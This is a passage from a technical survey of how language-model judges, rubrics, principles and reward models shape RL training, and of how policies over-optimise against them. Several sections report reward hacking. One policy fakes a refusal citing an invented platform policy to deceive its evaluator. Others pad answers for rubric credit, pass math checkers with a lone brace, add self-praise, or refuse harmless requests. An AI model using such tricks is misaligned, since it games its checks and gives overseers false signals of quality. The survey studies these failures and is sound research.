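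The examples that improved the 30B judge's agreement with people also made the policy trained on its labels less helpful. The policy gave nearly everyone the same reply, an apology followed by an offer to ask some questions. One user got this reply after mentioning a flight from Los Angeles to Atlanta. The examples dealt only with harm, and Yang and colleagues suspect that they weakened the parts of the instructions that asked for helpfulness. Without examples, the same judge agreed with people less often, but its policy still answered users' questions and was reasonably harmless. The examples had changed the goal as well as clarifying it, and measuring agreement on harmlessness could not detect the loss of helpfulness.

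Yang and colleagues' own method, RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), puts the task information in the prompt for writing answers. The model writes one answer under a prompt that asks for, say, an ethical response, and another under a prompt that asks for an unethical one. The first answer automatically gets the label "better", without the model judging the pair. Reward models fitted to these labels agreed with people on 52.4% of harmlessness pairs when the 7B model wrote the answers, and on 55.9% when the 30B model did. Moving the task information from the judging prompt to the writing prompt thus raised the 7B model's result by 17 points, whereas keeping it in the judging prompt and switching to the 30B model raised the result by 10.

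GPT-4 also compared the answers of policies trained on the judges' labels and RLCD policies, using labels from models of the same size for both. On harmlessness, examples in the judge's prompt raised the win rate against RLCD from 15% to 20% with the 7B judge and from 40% to 58% with the 30B judge. The larger judge again gained more, this time in downstream performance, though GPT-4 was the only evaluator. On helpfulness, examples raised the win rate from 29% to 37% with the 7B judge but left it about the same with the 30B judge (43% compared with 45%).

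To test whether RLCD's advantage came from its pairs or its labels, Yang and colleagues kept the pairs but had the model label them in the usual way, by judging which answer was better. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on RLCD's automatic labels in 86% of comparisons on harmlessness. With the 30B model, this fell to 55%, and on a story-outlining task GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the judge's labels 64% of the time. The 7B model could evidently write a better and a worse answer when prompted to, but couldn't reliably tell which was which. When the judge is that weak, task information is more useful for creating pairs with a known difference than for explaining how to compare them.

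## Rubrics, reference answers and written principles

The prompts in the experiments above mostly described the task and left the judge to decide what makes an answer good. Developers can also include the criteria for a good answer in the prompt. A rubric lists what the answer to a particular request should contain, a reference answer gives an example of a good one, and a written principle states a general aim, such as avoiding harm. With a detailed rubric, the judge only has to look for specific content, while with a general principle it still has to work out what the aim means in each case.

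### From criteria to a reward

To build a rubric reward, a person or a language model first writes criteria for a request and gives each one a weight. The judge then reads the policy's answer and gives a yes or no verdict on each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

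Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric below has four criteria, with the weights that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used for essential, important and optional content and for avoiding a common mistake.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | No | Yes |
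| Suggests a loose, clean dressing | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending ice or butter | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |

One wrong verdict can reverse the order. If the judge overlooks B's advice about seeing a doctor, B's reward falls by 0.24, to 0.66, which is below A's. A wrong verdict on the dressing would change a reward by only 0.10 and leave B ahead. The order matters because a common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares several answers to the same request and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Here the judge's mistake would teach the policy to leave out the advice about seeing a doctor.

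Each verdict counts for less when a rubric has more criteria, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that independent mistakes then average out. If the weights are equal and each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, the standard deviation of the reward error is 0.20 with four criteria and 0.10 with sixteen.

Adding criteria to a rubric can't correct a judge that gives credit too easily, because mistakes in the same direction don't average out. A policy can also learn to exploit such a judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' verdicts on medical answers with the majority vote of three leading models. OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the vote on 92.1% and 90.4% of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, although it has more parameters than GPT-OSS-20B.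 It gave credit that the panel denied in 37% of its verdicts, and denied credit that the panel gave in only 1%. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for this weakness by removing the required evidence from an answer and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o or o3-mini, given a reference answer, wrote a rubric for each question. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average. The model being trained wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

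The researchers used the rubric in two ways. In one, the judge gave separate verdicts, which a program combined with the formula above. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score produced better policies overall, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the information in the criteria rather than from combining separate verdicts.

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, this version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained on 1-to-10 scores without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. HealthBench may favour the method, because it grades answers by rubric and GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader. Neither problem applies to GPQA-Diamond, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy improved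 in general.

Another experiment trained policies on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations from it. All rubric results here use the single score.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
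| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as showing it a rubric written without one. Using the reference answer to write the rubric worked best. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the expert answers gave only 20.4%, so in this experiment those answers were more useful for judging than for imitation.

Small differences in these scores mean little, because a set-up that appears almost the same as the one in the last row scored 37.2% in another of the study's comparisons. In that comparison, having more criteria seems to have helped, since keeping only the essential ones lowered the score to 34.9%. The labels that marked some criteria as more important did not help, and removing them raised the score to 38.8%.

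### Does a rubric help a small judge more?

Gunjal and colleagues also repeated the medical training with judges of different sizes. The table gives the trained policy's score.

| Judge | Without rubric | With rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | +4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | +0.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | +2.6 |

The smallest judge gained the most, and with a rubric it trained a better policy than either of the larger Qwen judges. This supports the idea that criteria can make up for a judge's smaller size. But the gain does not shrink steadily as judges grow, since the 14B judge gained almost nothing and GPT-4o-mini gained more than the 32B judge. The study reports only one score per condition and no margins of error, so some of this unevenness may be due to chance.

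The pattern is clearer in the judges' accuracy. The researchers took about 3,000 answers approved by clinicians and had o3 write a worse version of each. Rubrics helped judges of every size score the approved answer above the worse one, and the smallest judges improved most. But the test suits rubrics, because one way o3 made answers worse was to remove details such as warnings and doses, and a checklist makes those omissions easy to spot.

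### Who writes the criteria

A model can both write a rubric and apply it. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the size of the model writing the rubric mattered less than whether it had a reference answer. Without reference answers, rubrics by Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to HealthBench scores of 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%, and GPT-4o's rubrics led to 34.2%. Giving o3-mini the reference answer raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%, more than any change of writer did.

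Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger gap between criteria written by people and by models. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, and people wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing either answer. Judges chose the better answer about 58% of the time with their own criteria and 27 percentage points more often with the human ones. More computation improved results with the human criteria but did little when judges used their own.

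The models mostly missed requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

In the HealthBench result, where a model's rubrics did as well as human ones, the model had a reference answer, which would have shown it many of the unstated requirements. The models in RubricBench had only the request, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a typical prompt for writing rubrics from the request alone. The judge outlines a strong answer and its likely failures, for which it can draw only on what it already knows, and then writes four to seven criteria.

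A rubric written from a reference answer may reward resemblance to that answer. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models scored human and machine-written sections of research papers. Human writing had a larger advantage when the rubric's author could see the human version, and this held with two different judges. The researchers had expected this effect and treated it as a bias. They also found that weak judges could not tell expert writing from a model's.

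Later work has also changed the weights. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) adapts a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates strong answers from weak ones. Depending on the policy, typical answers were 11% to 48% shorter than with an ordinary rubric reward. An ordinary weighted sum credits each easy point in an answer, which may encourage longer answers.

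### Giving the judge a reference answer

A reference answer can also go straight into the judge's prompt. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models of about 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges compared answers from five human-labelled datasets, and GPT-4o wrote most of the references. Average accuracy was 79.1% with a reference, up from 73.7% with the researchers' best reference-free prompt.

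Most of that gain depended on telling the judge how to use the reference. The best prompt told it to check facts against the reference and mark down unnecessary additions. Two earlier prompts that supplied a reference with less guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. With the first of these, replacing GPT-4o's reference with one written by the judge lowered accuracy by just 0.7 points, so a good reference apparently helps little when the prompt doesn't tell the judge what to compare.

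Shi and colleagues then used the method in training. They fine-tuned two small models on reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, and had each model judge pairs of its own answers. Judging with references raised the models' scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with judging without them. Both benchmarks use a language model as the evaluator.

In these experiments, a small judge used knowledge from a larger model, which had to write only one answer per request. The strongest judges have no better model to supply reference answers, although Shi and colleagues found that human-written references improved even GPT-4o's judgements. References also work better for questions with one good answer than for open-ended ones, where an excellent answer may be very different from the reference.

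### One general principle or many specific ones

Writing a rubric for every request takes work, so some developers use principles that apply to all requests. Constitutional AI used 16. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one would be enough.

Their specific set had four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The general set had nine wordings of the idea that the assistant should do what is best for humanity. A judge with 175 billion parameters labelled the same pairs of answers under each set, and the researchers fitted reward models to the labels. They tested whether the reward models preferred harmless answers to risky ones on questions about nine related traits.

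The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. It did worst on an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where the reward model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. With a specific principle, the judge doesn't have to infer that connection.

They also fitted reward models of five sizes, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, and the general principle appeared to work only at the largest. The judge that supplied the labels had 175 billion parameters throughout, and only the reward models trained on those labels varied in size, so this doesn't show that a general principle needs a large judge. Accuracy with the specific principles also jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters, so part of the difficulty was recognising the traits at all. Even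 the smaller reward models learned to recognise ordinary harmful content fairly well from the general principle.

The researchers then trained 175-billion-parameter policies. Crowdworkers found that a policy trained on the general principle and human helpfulness labels was nearly as harmless as one trained with Constitutional AI's principles. Without the helpfulness labels, the policy became evasive after about 250 training steps, apparently because "best for humanity" did too little to make the judge prefer answers that helped the user.

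Kundu and colleagues also warn that a general principle leaves the model to interpret it, and that the interpretation will depend on culture and language. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before people use the system.

Later papers have reused the general principle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) include one-rule and nine-rule versions as baselines for robots. *C3AI* (2025) cut a list of 58 Anthropic principles to 15 before training a model on them.

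### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI took the opposite approach a year after the Anthropic study. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that instructions such as "choose the less harmful response" give the judge too much discretion. For their experiments, they took a simplified example of a safety policy and broke it into short statements that a judge could check, such as whether an answer contains an apology or judgemental language. The judge estimates the probability that each statement is true. The reward adds these probabilities, with fitted weights, to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

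total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

The researchers generated four answers to each of several thousand prompts, including an ideal answer and some with known faults, and fitted the weights to rank these answers in the right order. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the judge's prompts.

The tests used judges of four sizes. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with a small fraction of its computation. A ranking error in the table means that a flawed answer received a higher total reward than the ideal one.

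| Judge | Training computation relative to Large | Accuracy on statements | Ranking errors, requests to refuse | Ranking errors, requests to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Even simple yes-or-no questions were much too hard for the smaller judges. The researchers refined the prompts with the large judge, their default, which may have widened the gap between it and the smaller ones. For example, when asked whether an answer expressed an inability to comply, the medium judge was right only 29% of the time, while the small judge was right 94% of the time.

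The total reward made far fewer mistakes than you would expect from the judges' accuracy. It uses probabilities, so a judge that says yes too often can still help if it gives higher probabilities when a statement is true. Fitting the weights can also give more influence to the statements a judge handles well. The worked example with the burn used fixed weights and yes-or-no verdicts, so it had neither safeguard.

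The remaining errors affected the trained policy. The four judges produced about equally safe policies, but policies trained with smaller judges refused more harmless requests. This matches the table, where small judges made most of their ranking errors on requests the policy should answer. Only the policy trained with the largest judge both avoided unnecessary refusals and refused in the intended style.

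With the large judge, the rules worked better than human safety labels. In a blind evaluation by the researchers, the policy trained with rules avoided unsafe content in 97% of cases and avoided unnecessary refusals in 97%. A policy trained on human labels avoided all unsafe content but refused about 15% of harmless requests.

### What explicit criteria leave out

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat general principles and detailed rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. They suggest that small judges may need precise criteria, while larger ones can manage with coarser ones. Gunjal and colleagues' results partly support this. When they replaced the rubric for each question with four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful), the trained policies did worse. A judge told only that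 an answer should be complete may overlook a missing warning against correcting acidosis too quickly.

But a stronger judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and its verdicts were mostly accurate. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the criteria in the training data had positive weights, and many rewarded including certain content, so adding material could raise the reward even if it made the answer worse.

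The loss can also appear on other tasks. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on health rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4, but its score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

Experts can lose information by using a rubric too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, describes a test in which attorneys assessed answers written at three levels of quality. The rank correlation was 0.91 when they compared answers directly and 0.15 when they used a rubric. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.38 and 0.20. The test reused existing rubrics, which may not have covered the differences between levels that the attorneys noticed when comparing answers directly.

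Mu and colleagues expected this problem with tasks such as essay writing, where good work is hard to define by rules. They recommend using rules for what is easy to specify and a reward model trained on human preferences for the rest. In their experiments, removing the helpfulness score from safety-related prompts made the policy refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

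## Exploitation of weaker and stronger judges during training

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, but training changes which answers the judge scores. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one kind of empty answer and gets everything else right. If one in a thousand of the policy's answers is of this kind, the judge is 99.9% accurate. But each time such an answer appears, the training algorithm rewards it and makes it more likely. By the end of training, the policy may write little else, and the judge is then wrong almost every time.

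Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how policies exploit judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. The six judges they measured were 93% to 99% accurate on the policy's own answers, but one accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of problems. The researchers predicted which flaw a policy would exploit by multiplying how often the starting policy writes a string by how often the judge accepts it. Their policy wrote 256 answers per training step, so a string that makes up 3% of answers and passes 63% of the time earns about five rewards a step. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the string with the highest product. That string also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs.

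A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Policies exploited a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three runs on hard problems. They exploited a version fine-tuned to check answers, which had 97.9% accuracy, in all three. Fine-tuning had improved the judge's verdicts on ordinary answers, but the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" 63% of the time, compared with 13% for its base model.

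Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a fake answer that passes is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. On easy problems, a fake answer competes with correct ones. The starting policy originally wrote the strings in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them. The experiments are good evidence about which flaw a policy finds first, but not about how soon it would find one in ordinary training.

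### Overoptimization and its formulas

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements of what happens as training continues. They needed so many measurements that human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each small model and scored the policy's answers with the large one.

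They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀. This is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained policy's answers, and it is zero if the two policies are the same. Their formulas use d, the square root of this divergence.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gain in reference reward R fitted

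R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly it wears off. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

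Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, however, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. Small and large reward models thus gave about the same early gain per unit of distance, but with a small one the reference reward began to fall at a shorter distance. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same distance.

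Random noise alone can't produce the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward is normally distributed too, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. The expected true gain is then a fixed share of the proxy gain,

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)),

so it grows more slowly but never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. A reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, for example, from data in which no answer was long enough to be tedious.

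*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the formula's exact form is less certain than the rise and fall it describes.

### Judges that reason and judges that do not

The 2022 reward models gave a score without writing anything. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the design with current models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* and added judges that reason before scoring. The reference evaluator, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned only from the scores. The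 reasoning judges also learned from the evaluator's written reasoning and then went through a round of reinforcement learning. The researchers then used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

| Judge | Score from the judge itself | Score from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Rises to near the maximum | Rises, then falls severely; larger judges delay the fall and usually give a higher peak |
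| Reasoning, 1.7B | Rises to near the maximum | Rises, then falls less severely |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B | Rises to near the maximum | Keeps rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps |

When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge was deceiving GPT-OSS-120B, even though the 4B and 8B judges had solved the problem by the study's own measure. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change in order to succeed, the Llama policy refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It then wrote a line that made the answer appear to have ended, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented policy as real in its reasoning and gave the answer a 9. The Llama policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

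The judging prompt already included an instruction to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. Rewriting the prompt to describe this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on a different evaluator with a different prompt. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% there and 86.2% on difficult technical prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. One of its tricks was to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met.

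Agreement with the reference evaluator on ordinary answers did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the non-reasoning 14B judge scored 87.8 and the reasoning 4B judge 85.9, yet the reference evaluator's scores collapsed only for policies trained with the 14B judge. The 4B judge's policies avoided this because the judge had learned from the reference evaluator's reasoning. When the researchers trained the 4B reasoning judge without that reasoning, its agreement fell by less than a point, but its policies failed like those trained with non-reasoning judges. Perhaps a judge that learns the evaluator's reasoning can be misled by the same arguments, so a policy that learns to fool the judge would also fool the evaluator.

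### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

In the May 2026 study that supplied the earlier comparison of rubric judges, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many of these credits all three models on a reference panel rejected. They tested the medical policies separately on HealthBench, the set of physician-written criteria.

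| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with panel, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejects, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejects, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
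| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the medical policy was mostly learning to earn undeserved credit. After step 200, the policy lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench, while its reward from the judge kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the panel better answers overall, but the share of their new credits that was undeserved rose by about the same 25 points.

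The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak judge, but the kinds of mistake and their proportions were nearly the same. In 36% of all these mistakes, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a treatment but not its dose. In 35% it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

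Each combination of judge and subject had one training run, and the two judges come from different model families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Biases planted in the judge

In these studies, the judge's flaws were unknown until a policy exploited them, but Wang and colleagues deliberately added flaws to the judging for their June 2026 testbed. One copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge scored each answer normally. Another copy checked for a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise, which earned the answer a bonus of 0.5. Comparing the rewards with and without the bonus shows when a policy starts to exploit it.

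A Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters did so in six of eight runs. In the other two, the feature probably appeared too rarely in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
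| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature favored by a judge's bias was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Within each task, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers, because training reinforced both together. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the policy took hundreds of steps longer to exploit it. A judge with a self-praise bias could therefore look safe in a short training run.

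Self-praise did the most damage once it emerged during training. The health policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus had raised it.

### What a stronger judge changes

Among judges of the same kind, a larger one mostly delays exploitation. The 2022 formula shows how a delay can be mistaken for prevention. For any β above zero the curve eventually turns down, but in reinforcement learning the distance to the peak grows exponentially as β shrinks. If α/β rises from 2 to 4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 20, which may be beyond the end of any practical training run. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little decline by step 450. The same model was the evaluator misled by invented policies in Liu and colleagues' study, where the reference score began its rapid rise only after 700 steps. The two set-ups differ too much to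 compare step by step, but a longer run in Mahmoud and colleagues' study might have exposed the same weakness.

A stronger judge can also change how a policy exploits it. Policies trained with weak judges got credit for vague or partial answers, which a better judge can detect. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges learned a trick that also worked on much more capable evaluators. This is worse than an ordinary collapse for anyone relying on those evaluators, because every score looks good.

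Training for the task can matter more than size. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, xVerify, a judge with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each of 14 kinds of fake answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, while a newer 35-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted essentially only one of the strings. However, xVerify only has to compare an answer with a known correct one, so similar robustness may be harder to achieve in open-ended judging. Further training of the judge also doesn't always help. Raychev and colleagues found that partly trained reasoning judges could produce better story writers than later, more accurate versions of the same judges.

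Some exploits target the task's own test of success rather than the judge. The NetHack agent that mistook another monster for the Oracle exploited that test, so a larger judge would not have fixed the problem.

### Whether more criteria help

More detailed criteria make a judge more accurate, but there is only weak evidence that they make it harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning 14B judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics raised its agreement with the reference evaluator from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning and from 87.8 to 89.7 after fine-tuning. The policies trained with the rubrics still collapsed in the same way.

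Part of the difficulty is that rubrics tend to reward answers for what they include. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, 90% of the weight was on criteria of this kind, and only 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training with the strong judge, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Adding more inclusion criteria would give the policy more things to mention. Criteria that penalise false or irrelevant statements might help more, but there are too many possible errors to list them all.

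Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rubric Dropout* that policies learn to exploit the judge partly because the criteria never change. A policy can satisfy "well organised" throughout training by opening every answer with a tidy summary. They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is about 20 times as expensive, as the reference evaluator. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and medical rubrics, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the judge's score climbed to 72%.

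Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a request so that the rewards remain comparable. On science questions, this raised the 8B policy's average reference score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The gains on medical questions were 1 to 2 points. The peak scores hardly changed. The remedy slowed exploitation but did not stop it, as the science scores still fell by 16 to 18 points from their peaks, compared with 21.5 points without it.

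Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when some of them repeat each other. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises that to 50%, and it improved the reference scores further.

### Updating the judge, using a panel and stopping early

Since much of the damage comes from answers the judge has never seen, an obvious response is to collect labels on the policy's new answers and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If retraining happens k times at equal intervals and the coefficients stay the same, the final gain is

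R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using four judges in turn would multiply the gain by about 2.4 at the distance where the gain from a single judge would peak. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the formula must fail for large k because the gain can't grow without limit. The calculation also assumes that the new labels are correct. If an exploit also works on the source of the labels, retraining teaches the judge to accept it.

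A narrower update blocks an exploit once someone has noticed it. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one of the strings their policies exploited. The policies then exploited a different string, and in three runs it was the string the researchers had predicted before training.

A panel of judges helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Three judges that each accept a fake answer 30% of the time will all accept it only 2.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they share the same weakness. The invented policies fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their panel from three companies and checked it against medical and science experts. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' no better than its members' individual verdicts did, which suggests that the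 members tend to be wrong about the same criteria. That check used ordinary answers from older models, so it provides little evidence about how well a panel would resist a policy trained to fool it.

Early stopping aims to end training near the peak of the reference reward, before further training lowers it. A penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where it did not improve the reference reward at any given distance from the initial policy. Liu and colleagues tried a penalty with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and the policies exploited the judge at all four strengths tested.

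How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit, although it can still exploit errors. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the limit by only about 40%. The predicted shape fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

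A developer needs a sign that the peak has passed, which the judge's score doesn't provide. Mahmoud and colleagues found one that needs no other evaluator. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal important criteria the rubric omits.

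An outside evaluator can signal when to stop training only until the policy learns to fool it. Liu and colleagues' reference score was still rising after the answers had turned into refusals, so it would not have worked as a stopping signal. Wang and colleagues tested an AI agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones, and looks for patterns that have spread among high-scoring answers. In the six runs with exploitation, the agent identified when it began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six. Each of these runs contained a single planted bias, so the results don't show how well the agent would handle several biases at once or how often it would raise a false alarm.

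## Tests of a reward and what they predict

Training a policy is the most direct way to find out whether a reward works, but it takes a lot of compute, and the result also depends on factors other than the reward. Researchers therefore often compare rewards using a statistic that does not require a full training run.

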